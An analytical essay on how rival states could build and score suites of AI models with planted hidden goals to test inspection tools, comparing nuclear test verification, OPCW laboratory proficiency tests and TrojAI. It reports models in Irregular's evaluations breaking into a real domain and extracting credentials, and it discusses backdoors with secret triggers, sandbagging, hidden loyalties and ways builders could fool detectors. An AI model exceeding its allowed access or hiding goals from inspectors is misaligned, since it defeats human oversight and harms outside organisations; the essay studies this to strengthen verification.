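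The main weakness of joint training is that both states know which goals were planted. An engineer who leaked the list to A's tool developers could greatly raise tool A's score. The states could keep the builders away from the tool teams until the scoring was over, but each would have to trust the other to enforce this among its own staff. It would be safer for both states to submit finished tools before the builders chose any goals, because a leak would then come too late to help. This works for software but not for human auditors like the teams in Anthropic's 2025 game, because a colleague could tip them off at any time before they reported.

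Joint approval also gives each state a veto. In the earlier example, state A's tool found 80 percent of type 1 goals, which show up in ordinary answers, but only 20 percent of type 2 goals, which need a secret trigger. State A could reject every type 2 goal as unrealistic, and its tool would then score 80 percent. State B would probably object, unless it was planning to use type 2 goals itself. Neither state would want to show the other's engineers its best ways of hiding a goal, so the suite would probably contain only methods that both already knew.

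### Contributing half each

Each state could instead build half the suite with its own staff and methods, and keep the answers for its half secret until the scoring. Tool A would then examine B's models without access to the answers, and tool B would do the same with A's models. In a cross-test, both tools examine both halves. The detection rates below are hypothetical.

| | A-built models | B-built models | Whole suite |
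|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 80% | 35% | 57.5% |
| Tool B | 40% | 75% | 57.5% |

Over the whole suite the tools tie at 57.5 percent, well above the one-third detection rate needed to deter cheating in the earlier example. But each tool owes much of its score to its own side's models. Tool A does 45 points better on them and tool B 35 points better, so the average builder advantage is

[(80 − 35) + (75 − 40)] / 2 = 40 points.

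The states need results from both tools because tool A's gap of 45 points could have two causes. A's models might suit tool A, or B's models might be harder for any tool. The two tools together average 60 percent on A's models and 55 percent on B's, so B's are slightly harder. That difference adds 5 points to tool A's gap and takes 5 from tool B's, so it cancels out in the 40-point average of the two gaps. If each side had built 25 models, chance could move that average by about 18 points either way, so the states could be confident that an advantage existed.

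A will be inspecting B's models, so the relevant rate for tool A is its 35 percent on the B-built half. For tool B, it is the 40 percent on the A-built half. Counting only these results removes the builder advantage from the scores and makes the test more like a real inspection, although B's test models may still differ from the models it deploys.

The lower scores also change what the states can conclude. Tool A barely passes the one-third threshold and falls short of the 40 percent that B, fearing false accusations, would require if the false-alarm rate were 10 percent. Tool B's 5-point lead is very weak evidence that it is the better tool, because with 25 models on each side, the uncertainty in that difference is about 27 points either way.

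### Building only for the rival's tools

If a tool's results on its own state's models don't count, the states could skip those runs. A would build models only for testing tool B, and B only for testing tool A. This would halve the number of inspections and make private marks pointless, because a state's tool would never be run on the models that state had marked. But the states could no longer measure builder advantage, which requires running each tool on both states' models.

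This design also lets B decide how well tool A scores. If B made half of its models impossible to solve, tool A's rate would fall from 35 to 17.5 percent, and B could argue that A's inspectors would learn nothing. To do this, B could hide the goals behind long secret triggers or train them in so weakly that they hardly showed. It could also submit a model with no hidden goal and a record falsely saying it had one. If A responded in the same way, tool B's rate would drop to 20 percent, and officials who opposed inspection could cite both results.

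B could also raise the score. If it planned to hide goals and wanted A to feel safe, it could send models that confessed when asked. Tool A's score would then depend mostly on what B wanted A to believe. The same incentives exist when each state contributes half the test models and only rival-built models count.

### Requiring models that someone can solve

A rule against impossible models would need a test of what is possible. The SAT Competition has had to write such a test. It compares SAT solvers, which are programs that determine whether any combination of true-or-false values makes a logical formula true. Under its *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, each team in the main contest must submit 20 new problems, and at least 10 must be neither too easy nor too hard. A problem is too easy if MiniSat, a small standard solver, can finish it within a minute, and too hard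 if the team's own solver cannot finish it within an hour.

The competition also uses these contributions to refresh its problems. Froleyks, Heule and Iser (2021) explain that the new problems join those of earlier years in a standard collection, which developers use to improve their solvers. A fixed set would soon have the same weakness as AuditBench's published answers. The rules also limit each participant to four solvers in the main contest, which leaves less room to enter many versions and keep the luckiest.

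A similar rule for test models could exclude any goal that an inspector can easily find just by talking to the model, such as the excessive concern for animal welfare in AuditBench. To exclude goals that are too hard to find, the rule could also require the builder to show that some tool can find the goal without being given the answer.

If the builder may use its own tool for this, the builder advantage returns. Suppose B trains 100 candidate models, of which tool B can solve 75 and tool A 35, and that whether one tool can solve a model is independent of whether the other can. Tool B but not tool A could then solve about 49 of the candidates. If B had a copy of tool A, it could pick 25 of these 49. Every model would satisfy the rule, and tool A would score zero.

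B would also have to prove that its tool was blind to the goal. Since B knows the goal, it could give the tool a hint and then present the evidence as a discovery. A could insist on running B's tool itself, but B might not want to hand it over.

The states could instead accept a model if either tool solves it. This prevents B from submitting models that no tool can solve, but it also inflates the scores. On B's honest candidates, at least one tool would succeed with

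1 − (0.65 × 0.25) = 0.84,

or 84 percent. Tool A solves 35 of every 84 models that remain, so its score rises from 35 to about 42 percent. By the same calculation, tool B's score on A's models rises from 40 to about 45 percent. Tool A now appears to pass the 40 percent threshold, although it has not improved. The rule has removed the goals that neither tool can find, which are the ones a state intent on cheating would use. To limit the damage, the states could publish both figures and the number of models that nobody solved.

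The SAT Competition can tolerate its own-solver rule for reasons that would not apply here. If 20 teams contributed equally, each would supply only 5 percent of the problems, whereas each of two states would supply half. Teams must also make their source code available. Most importantly, nobody has to trust a team about the answer to its problem. If a solver finds values that make a formula true, anyone can check them by substitution. If it reports that no such values exist, the main contest requires a proof that a separate program can check, and a wrong answer or proof leads to disqualification.

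### The Joint Verification Experiment, 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union once ran something close to a cross-test. The Americans wanted to measure nuclear explosions with CORRTEX, which uses a cable placed beside the bomb, while the Soviets favoured distant seismic stations. In September 1987 their foreign ministers agreed in principle to hold an experiment but could not agree on the method, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. A joint statement that December said each side would be able to measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's site.

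Specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes the purpose as letting nuclear experts cross-check the accuracy of the methods. JPRS's *Arms Control* (1988), a US government collection of translated foreign press reports, includes Soviet accounts of the work. Soviet equipment reached the United States in June 1988, and at the end of that month each side gave the other complete data on five of its past explosions to support the seismic method. Specialists at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, spent months drilling a hole for the bomb and another 10 to 15 metres away for the American sensors.

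The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second near Semipalatinsk on 14 September, 642 metres underground. Teams from both countries took hydrodynamic measurements on site, tracking the shock wave close to the bomb, as CORRTEX does. Each country also used its own seismic stations. The chief American negotiator put his country's costs at about $25 million, and the Soviet estimate was 20 million roubles.

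The Nevada result embarrassed the American side. Van der Vink and Paine, citing the *Washington Post*, report that CORRTEX measured the American explosion at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The Soviet news agency TASS ran the story under a headline about the American measuring device registering an American "violation". TASS also reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, which it said was the planned yield. The State Department maintained that the explosion had complied with the treaty.

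If the true yield was 140 kilotons, the American readings were 11 to 16 percent too high. That is well within the claimed factor of 1.3, so the readings do not show that CORRTEX was less accurate than advertised. Van der Vink and Paine make the same point and add that any method will sometimes give readings above the limit when the true yield is just below it. For years, American officials had treated similar readings of Soviet explosions as likely violations. The Nevada test showed them that a state complying with the limit, in this case their own, could appear to have broken it.

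Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification*, combined estimates from two kinds of seismic wave to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet explosion, which was within the agreed range. They used calibration curves that seismologists had derived earlier, so the method was not fitted to the explosion being measured. Their estimate could then be compared with the hydrodynamic measurements from the site.

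The US government refused to release the yield of the Soviet test, even though, according to van der Vink and Paine, the Soviet Union had given permission. A former US ambassador to the talks later said that the two sides had never agreed to release the data. The refusal mattered because outside scientists had few explosions of known yield. Van der Vink and Paine could plot only four Soviet explosions against seismic readings from Norway, and all four readings fell within the factor of 1.3 claimed for CORRTEX. The withheld data, which included five earlier Soviet tests, would have added six points. If two states cross-tested inspection tools, either could similarly block an embarrassing result unless they had agreed on publication beforehand.

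Both governments interpreted the experiment in favour of their own method. On the day of the Soviet explosion, the White House announced that the two tests had demonstrated the effectiveness of CORRTEX, "our preferred method", and should allow Moscow to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The joint analysis had not yet begun, and the Soviet negotiator Igor Palenykh said it would start a month later. Palenykh was already saying that the distant seismic method must play a leading role, though he expected the two sides to combine it with parts of the American method.

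### What the experiment changed in the treaty

The final agreement combined the methods. The University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1974) reproduces the treaty and its later protocol. When one side planned a test above 50 kilotons, the other could take hydrodynamic measurements beside it, record it at designated seismic stations in the testing country, or do both. For tests above 35 kilotons, the other side could inspect the site and take rock samples, but above 50 kilotons it had to choose between such an inspection and hydrodynamic measurement.

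The protocol also gave each side a right to calibrate its measurements. If one side planned a test above 50 kilotons with an unusual layout, the other could demand a "reference test" with a standard layout and measure it on site. It could then compare its remote measurements of the two explosions. The reference explosion had to be between 300 metres and 2 kilometres from the unusual one, at a similar depth and on the same side of the water table. These conditions kept the geology similar, which avoided the kind of error that came from applying a Nevada formula to Soviet sites.

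An AI agreement could include an equivalent right. If B deployed a model with an unusual design, A could ask for a test model built from the same base model by similar methods. A would learn more from running its tool on that test model than on a public Llama model. But B might refuse to let A's tool run on something so close to its deployed system, and A would still have to know what B had planted in the test model.

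The protocol also dealt with distrust of the measuring equipment. The inspecting side delivered two identical sets of its main hydrodynamic equipment. The host chose one for the inspectors to use and could examine the other for up to 30 days. For the sensors and some cables, the host mixed the two sets at random before choosing, so a doctored part could end up in either. The inspectors also had to fit their cables with devices that blocked signals unrelated to the measurement. The host supplied these devices and controlled them during the test.

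Software is easy to copy, so A could give B a copy of tool A to examine and prove that A's inspectors were running the same version. But reading an AI investigator's weights reveals less about how it works than taking a cable apart reveals about the cable. B might study its copy for 30 days and still miss a hidden response to A's private marks.

The experiment's contribution to ratification in December 1990 is harder to judge. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation directly credits the experiment's success for ratification. Van der Vink and Paine attribute the long delay mainly to disputes inside the US government about whether to limit testing at all, which two explosions could not have resolved. Relations between the two countries were also improving. Some participants valued the personal contact more than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team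 in Nevada, said the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists.

### Equipment that Britain and Norway built together

American and Soviet teams brought their own instruments to each other's sites, but Britain and Norway later designed one together, called an information barrier. To confirm that a container holds a nuclear warhead, an inspector can measure its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal secrets about the warhead's design. An information barrier processes the measurement internally and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. The UK Government's *UK arms control verification programme* states that both parties need full confidence in the device for the system to work, since neither sees the data behind the result.

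Britain and Norway agreed on a design and built two prototypes, one in each country (Hoibraten, 2011, *UK Norway Vertic Collaboration*). They kept the device simple and modular and used cheap parts that anyone could buy. They first tried the prototypes in the field in June 2009, during a mock inspection in Norway. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear-armed host, and Britain, which has them, played the inspector (UK Government, 2010). They swapped roles for a 2010 visit that focused more on how safety and security rules affect verification, according to a presentation on the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's website (JAEA, 2016).

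Swapping roles could also help states that build test models. Engineers who had tried to find goals in a rival's models would know what makes a test model unfair, and tool developers who had built test models would know how easily a planted goal can fail. It could also help if A and B each trained a model from the same agreed recipe, because each would have a copy it had made itself and they could compare the two.

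Britain and Norway are allies who were acting out a conflict of interest, and they had to agree on much less than the builders of a test suite would. Their joint team replaced weapons material with cobalt-60, a radioactive substance that reveals nothing about warheads. A hidden goal with no military meaning would be a similar substitute, but it would be harder to confirm than cobalt-60, which either country could identify with an ordinary detector. Even with these advantages, the work took years. *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research* reports that in 2010–2015 the project was still studying how to build technology in which both parties could maintain confidence.

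### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Several methods can measure an explosion's yield, each using different evidence. The Soviet Union could measure the American explosion in Nevada from Soviet territory and compare the result with a measurement from a cable ten metres from the bomb. Even when the results differed, both were measurements of the same physical quantity, and neither method depended on what the Americans said about the bomb.

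A planted goal is much harder to measure independently. To check B's record of a test model without relying on B, A has to inspect the model with the same tools that the model is supposed to calibrate. If a tool finds no sign of the goal that B recorded, the tool may have failed or the record may be false. Other tools could help, but they might all have the same weakness.

Before 1988, the nuclear rivals had a similar problem, because neither side could confirm the yields the other announced. On-site measurement largely solved this. For AI models, the nearest equivalent is to observe or repeat the training and then test the finished model with the builder's help.

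### What training records can prove

A training record contains the base model, data, code, settings and random numbers that the builder used. It lets a rival see how the builder meant to plant the goal. Secrecy need not stop B from sharing the record if B started from a public model and invented the training data for the suite, as AuditBench's builders did.

The record alone doesn't prove how B trained the model, because B could leave out some of the data or train the model further afterwards. Even reading all the data might not reveal what the model learned, as with the model that learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers.

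### What repeated training can prove

A could check the record by repeating the training with the same base model, data, code and random numbers. If it got exactly the same weights, it would know that the recorded steps were enough to produce B's model. Any unrecorded data that had changed the weights would have made the results differ. Planting a goal takes far less computing than training a base model, so a state could probably repeat many of these runs.

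An exact match can be difficult because AI chips sometimes add numbers in a different order, which leads to tiny rounding differences that grow during training. The states could use settings that prevent this, though training would be slower. Or they could accept small differences, but that would give a dishonest builder some room to hide changes.

A could also repeat the training with new random numbers that both states had helped to choose. If the new model acquired the same goal, the recipe would be reliable. If B had hidden a backdoor by tampering with the original random numbers, the new model should lack it. The states could then use the new model in the suite.

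Neither kind of repetition would expose a second goal that came from the agreed data or was already in the base model. Repeating the training would plant a goal from the data again and leave a goal in the base model intact. To rule out a goal in the base model, A would have to repeat the base model's original training, which would be far more expensive and require data that the developer may not have published. The two states could train a small model together from scratch, but inspection tools that worked on it might fail on the much larger models that states deploy.

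### What behavioural checks can prove

Once the scoring is over, B can show A how to bring out the planted behaviour. In the sandbagging game, the red team could do this with a password. For other behaviours, A could run B's chosen prompts on both the test model and the base model and compare the answers. The states could set a pass mark in advance, as the researchers who rechecked 13 AuditBench models did.

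Such a check would expose a builder who had submitted a clean model with a false record, or a model whose goal was too weak to matter. No blind tool would need to find the goal, so the states could keep very difficult models in the suite. They would have to exclude only models whose builders could not demonstrate the goal even with full knowledge of it.

A demonstration is stronger evidence of a model's behaviour than of its goal. A model that praises Russian policy might have the goal of helping Russia, or it might have learned to praise whichever government the prompt mentions first. Builders can narrow the possibilities by testing the model in situations that were not in its training data, as Anthropic did for its 2025 auditing game. Several goals could still be consistent with the model's answers in every situation tested, and the two states might then disagree about whether an inspection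 tool had identified the right one.

### Why a second goal could remain

B can prove that a model has a planted goal with only a few examples of it, but to prove that the model has no other, A would have to know how it responds to every possible input. Suppose A tried a million random prompts and saw nothing suspicious. A could then be 95 percent confident that fewer than about three prompts in a million would trigger a hidden behaviour. But if the trigger were a phrase of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 100 billion billion possible phrases, and a million prompts would test only a tiny fraction of them. Access to the weights might not help either, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues have described undetectable backdoors.

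This affects the two rates differently. A tool's detection rate depends on how often it identifies the goal in B's record, and B can show that the model has that goal. A second goal could still distort the rate, for example if the tool reported it instead and the scorers counted a miss. The false-alarm rate depends entirely on clean models, and B has no comparable way to show that a model is clean.

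B could exploit this by hiding goals in models that it labels clean. In the first scoring example, the tool flagged 5 of the 50 models labeled clean, for a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. If B had secretly planted goals in those five, the tool was right to flag them, and its true false-alarm rate might be close to zero. A would believe that one in three of the tool's alarms was false when nearly all were correct. A might then hesitate to accuse B when the tool found a real hidden goal.

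Joint training would make this harder, since B would have to hide the extra goal from A's engineers. The states could also make all their clean models from one public base model, using data that both had checked. If the base model had a hidden goal, a tool that could find it would probably report the same goal in many of the clean models, which would suggest that the goal came from the base model. If no existing tool could find the goal, both states would continue to count those models as clean.

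## Giving the design to a third party

An outside designer could not prove that its clean models were clean either, but it would have less reason to lie about them or bias the suite because, unlike A and B, it would have no inspection tool to promote and no deployed model to hide. Neither state's tool would be tested on models that its own engineers had trained.

Arms control offers some support for this idea. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. They examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found that multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international organisation 47.4 percent of the time, but bilateral treaties did so only 4.9 percent of the time. Two rivals usually inspected each other. Under a 1987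 treaty, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The figures show what states chose without measuring how well it worked, and they concern inspectors rather than test designers. Still, they suggest that the United States and China would be departing from usual bilateral practice if they gave the design to a third party.

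### How chemists test each other's laboratories

Chemical weapons inspectors already rely on tests that rival states help to run. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the treaty that bans these weapons. When its inspectors collect a sample, for example after an alleged attack, it can send the sample to laboratories it has designated for such work. According to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, any laboratory in a member state can seek this status, but it must meet quality standards and keep passing proficiency tests.

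In a proficiency test, laboratories have 15 days to identify chemicals that someone has added to samples. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* describes the 48th test, held in 2020, in which the samples were hand sanitiser and body oil from an imaginary poisoning. Ordinary ingredients such as glycerin made traces of the added chemicals harder to isolate. A Chinese military laboratory graded the reports of all 22 participants, including Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which got an A.

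The OPCW can prepare the samples and grade the reports itself, but member states' laboratories often volunteer for one of the two jobs.

| Test | Prepared the samples | Graded the reports |
|---|---|---|
| 48th (2020) | OPCW's own laboratory | China |
| 56th (2024–25) | United Kingdom | Brazil |
| 58th (2025–26) | South Korea | Spain |
| 59th (2026, as scheduled) | Belgium | China |
| 60th (2026–27, as scheduled) | Norway | United States |

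The pairing for the 56th test comes from OPCW (2025). The plans for the 59th and 60th come from a schedule by OPCW (2025), which also shows that rotation depends on volunteers. When the OPCW issued the schedule, nobody had offered to help with the 61st test. Without volunteers, the OPCW's laboratory can do both jobs, as it did in a trial test on biological toxins with 28 participants (OPCW, 2026).

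Helping to run a test counts towards a laboratory's own record. OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015) require a designated laboratory to take a test, prepare samples or grade reports at least once a year. A helper that does its job properly receives an A without having identified anything. Livermore had earned 11 consecutive annual As by 2020, and three of them came from grading. OPCW's *Designation of Laboratories for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2015), which covers a separate series of tests, limits this credit. A laboratory can use an A for helping in only one of its last two tests, so it has to prove its skill at least every other time.

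OPCW (2026) reports that in the 58th test, for example, 25 laboratories were graded on finding seven chemicals. Twelve identified them all with enough supporting data and received an A. Eight fell one short and received a B, three received a C and two a D. Both Chinese laboratories, both Russian ones and Livermore received an A. The participants discussed the preliminary results at a meeting and then had two weeks to comment and say whether they accepted their grades. The OPCW published every laboratory's result. Any laboratory that had made an error had to explain the cause and the remedy before it could enter another test.

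A designated laboratory needs three As, or two As and a B, in its last three tests to count as successful. One that fails may lose its designation or keep it under suspension, and either way the OPCW stops sending it real samples. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists four of the 29 designated laboratories as under suspension in March 2026.

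Under the biomedical rules, a false alarm carries a heavier penalty than a miss. A laboratory that misses several chemicals faces suspension, but one that reports a chemical that isn't there loses its designation. A laboratory also loses its designation for colluding or falsifying results.

### What carries over to planted goals

AI states could copy the division of labour. One country's engineers could plant the goals, another's could grade the inspectors' reports, and A and B would take the test. Belgium or Norway could probably plant the goals if they started from a public base model. Changing the builder each round would also make it harder for developers to fit their tools to one builder's habits.

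Even A and B could take turns as builder or grader, provided that neither entered its own tools in a round it built or graded. When one of South Korea's two designated laboratories prepared the samples for the 58th test, the other did not enter. That may have been a coincidence, but two rival states could make this kind of abstention a rule.

Dividing the work does not by itself prevent leaks. A 1998 OPCW document on the grading laboratory's role requires the organisation to tell the laboratory what the samples contain. At least two institutions therefore know the answers before the results are final, and in an AI test any of them could pass the answers to a tool developer.

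The severe penalty for false alarms would be a useful correction to AuditBench, whose investigator could make nine wrong guesses at no cost. But a single error could not disqualify an AI tool unless its false-alarm rate was extremely low. A tool that wrongly flags 1 percent of clean models would flag at least one in a set of 50 with a probability of

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39.

The tool would fail about two times in five, although it is ten times more precise than the one in the first scoring example. The states would do better to set a maximum false-alarm rate and use enough clean models to measure it.

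The OPCW also tests laboratories during real work by sending control samples with known contents along with the authentic ones. A laboratory that analyses both well can earn an A for its next proficiency test. Similarly, a secretariat could place a test model among the models awaiting inspection without telling the inspectors. This would measure how well they do when they don't know whether there is anything to find. It would work only if the test model closely resembled B's deployed models, and B might not supply anything similar enough.

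The OPCW's task is also easier because other laboratories can check a disputed sample with different instruments, as the nuclear rivals could with a disputed yield. Chemical weapons have also changed little. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that inspection procedures from 1997 largely still work, while AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. So a designer of test models would have to keep learning new ways of hiding goals.

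### Concealment methods the designer doesn't know

An outside designer can read published research on planting goals but can't see what A and B have developed in secret. A designer who didn't know about type 2 goals, which have a secret trigger, would honestly report that tool A finds 80 percent of hidden goals. The suite that A tilted in its own favour gave only 68 percent. If B was planning to use type 2 goals, it would benefit more from the designer's ignorance than from A's bias.

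The designer could ask both states to describe, in confidence, their best methods of hiding goals. The states would have the same reasons to hold back as in a joint project, and a designer that collected such methods would become an attractive target for spies. The designer could also pay independent researchers to invent new methods. This would widen the suite without requiring either state to reveal anything, but nobody could tell how closely the researchers' methods resembled those the states were using.

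### The designer's picture of the threat

AuditBench shows how a designer's worries can shape a suite. Ten of its 11 researchers worked at Anthropic or belonged to its fellowship programme, and the planted behaviours include a secret loyalty to Russia but none to the United States or China. Nothing suggests they meant to favour any country. For people employed or funded by an American company, Russia was an obvious example of a power that might want a disloyal model.

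The choice also affects the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on six behaviours, including secret loyalty. The tools were therefore tuned to detect loyalty to Moscow, but not to Washington or Beijing. A Chinese team might have made the opposite choice for equally ordinary reasons.

Those who help the OPCW prepare its tests have similar freedom. British government scientists who prepared samples for the 56th test also created realistic scenarios of suspected chemical releases, according to Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*. Another country prepares the next test, so no single view of a likely attack has to dominate for long.

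A designer of test models could reduce the problem within a single suite by training the same model several times and changing only the country it favours. One version might favour Russia, and others the United States, China or an invented country. Comparing the scores would show whether a tool found some loyalties more often than others. But the suite would still reflect the designer's view that loyalty to a government is the danger, and might leave out models that are loyal to a company or that acquired a goal by accident.

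### What a funder can ask for

Test models require a base model, chips and skilled staff, and whoever pays for these can set conditions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, faced this problem when it built FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. It approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI, whose models would be tested on the problems.

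Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI has the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 problems for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written agreement to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

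Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but did not receive permission until shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about the arrangement. Epoch AI acknowledges that the contract would have allowed it to tell them an AI company was the sponsor, so it cannot blame OpenAI for all of the secrecy.

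None of this shows that OpenAI misused the problems, but the arrangement left Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, unable to confirm OpenAI's score. Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu wrote in a reply in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that there was a verbal agreement not to use the problems for training. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's reported results were accurate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for them until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

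If A funded a test suite on the same terms, A would own the test models and know most of the planted goals. B could see neither without A's permission, so it would have no reason to accept the scores. Equal contributions from both states would remove A's advantage, but either could then threaten to stop paying after a bad result. To prevent this, they could pay for several years in advance, give up the right to withdraw the money, and publish the contract.

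Even a well-funded outside designer would probably depend for its base models, as AuditBench did, on companies that publish their models' weights. It could at least use American and Chinese base models in equal numbers, so that neither state would have ready-made white-box tools for the whole suite.

### Leaks and political pressure

An outside designer would have the answers to a test that two powerful governments wanted to influence. If an employee leaked the answers to A's tool developers, B might be unable to distinguish a higher score caused by the leak from a real improvement in tool A.

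The OPCW's experience suggests that an AI test designer should expect attempts to steal its answers or replace its leaders. In 2018 the Dutch authorities expelled four Russian intelligence officers whom they accused of trying to hack into the OPCW's network. In 2002 its member states removed the first Director-General, José Bustani, after a campaign by the United States, and an international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. But the Chinese laboratory's grading of American work in 2020 shows that the test programme can function despite such conflicts.

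Salaries would add to the risk. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A designer that paid its staff like inspectors would struggle to hire people who could build convincing test models, and those it hired might hope to work next for a company in one of the two states. The OPCW also limits staff to seven years and loses expertise as a result. The same limit at a test designer would regularly put people who knew which goals had been planted in earlier test models back on the job market. Frequently replacing the test models would make that knowledge less valuable.

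### One flaw in everybody's test

A single designer's mistake can affect every state that uses the suite. Several AI companies learned this in the summer of 2026 from working with Irregular, a Tel Aviv firm that tests how well unreleased models can hack. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Meta attributed its case to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" that gave a model internet access.

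Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures to a single test scenario, in which a model had to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into the company's production database. The engineers invented a name for the company without noticing that it matched a real internet domain, and they unintentionally left internet access on. The instructions gave the addresses of the simulated targets, and nearly all runs stayed inside the simulation. In a few, models mistook the real domain for part of the exercise, broke in, extracted credentials and reached a production database.

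The mistake was hard to spot because such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The firm normally had only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, and monitoring software had to distinguish unauthorised attacks from the many it was supposed to allow. Irregular has since promised more manual review and regular checks that its invented names have not become real.

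The damage from an error in a suite of test models might be less visible. Suppose the designer's training data accidentally left the same odd phrase in every test model but in none of the clean ones. Both states' tools could learn to look for that phrase and score too well as a result. Comparing their results would not reveal the error, and no outside company would report it.

Using two designers would raise the chance of some mistake but lower the chance of an undetected one. If each had a 10 percent chance of making a serious mistake, a suite from a single designer would be wholly flawed 10 percent of the time. If two designers each built half and made their mistakes independently, both halves would be flawed only 1 percent of the time. Exactly one half would be flawed 18 percent of the time, but the tools would then probably do better on one half than on the other, and the states would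 know to look for the reason. The benefit shrinks if both designers use the same published recipe, because both halves could then have its flaws.

### Candidates that both countries might accept

The obvious candidates differ in whether the United States and China would have a say.

| Candidate | Are both the United States and China members? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| International network of government AI institutes | No, at its 2024 launch it included only the United States | China would have to trust its rival's partners |
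| A neutral state, such as Singapore | Not applicable | It depends on other countries' chips and base models |
| A new UN-linked body | They could be, as in the OPCW | It would be slow to set up and hard to staff |
| A private evaluator, such as Irregular | Not applicable | Its income comes from the companies it tests |

The network of AI institutes has the most relevant expertise. Its members include the UK AI Security Institute, which ran the sandbagging game. But the network began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, and China was not one of them. Beijing could reasonably regard a suite from the network as one its rival had helped design.

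Singapore is also a founding member of the network, which may weaken its claim to neutrality. Singapore's AI Safety Institute has some experience of confidential testing. Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot in August with the institute and three other organisations to test a Gemini model on benchmarks hidden from the developer. The pilot involved an American company's model, so it does not show that a Chinese developer would accept the same arrangement.

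Private evaluators can act faster than governments, but Irregular's position shows why a rival state might not trust one. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and two American investors led its $80 million funding round in 2025, according to EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026). Irregular also waited for the customers involved to comment before publishing its account of the evaluation incidents. That was ordinary courtesy to clients, but a state waiting to learn whether a test was flawed would want the designer to tell both sides at the same time.

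An organisation like the OPCW is the only one of the four types in which the United States and China already take part on equal terms, with two designated laboratories each. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new AI treaty organisation based on the OPCW, with continuous monitoring of computing and on-site inspections, but do not discuss who would build its test models. Like the OPCW, it could keep a small staff and ask laboratories in different countries to build and grade each round. The United States and China would still have to agree on which countries could volunteer, and each would probably object to some of the other's allies.

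## Keeping part of the test secret

The states can withhold some test models from the people who develop inspection tools and use those models only for scoring, no matter who builds them. This holdout set shows how well a tool works on models its developers have not practised on. If a tool finds 80 percent of the goals in the known suite and 50 percent in comparable secret models, the 30-point gap probably comes from tuning the tool to the known suite or from choosing a version that happened to score well on it.

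Keeping some models secret does not correct a bias they share with the known models. Suppose the builder of the suite on which tool A scored 68 percent used the same mix of goals in the secret models. Tool A would score about 68 percent on those too. It would still find only 20 percent of the goals in B's models if B used secret triggers, and A might take the matching scores as confirmation that the tool was good.

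### TrojAI's hidden models

TrojAI, the US programme on backdoor detection, scored tools on hidden models for about four years. Its testers, mainly at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, built 19,264 models for tasks ranging from image recognition to malware analysis, and put backdoors in about half of them. The image round of February 2021, for example, had 1,007 published models for practice, 288 in the hidden test set and another 288 in the holdout set.

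The testers ran each detector as a self-contained software package on a virtual machine with no network connection, so the teams never received the hidden models. Reese and colleagues explain that if the testers had sent out the models, people could have solved the problem by hand. A team could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours and received a score each time. It could also try the detector on a few published models on the same system, to find software faults before the real test.

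The earlier comparison of test and holdout scores suggested that this arrangement dealt well with tuning, but it helped less with differences between rounds. One team's detectors from February 2021 did well on that round's models but not on those from the two earlier image rounds. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors still worked when the network design or source data was new, but were extremely sensitive to training settings, such as how fast a model learned and for how long. Secret models from a builder who never varied those settings would not expose this weakness.

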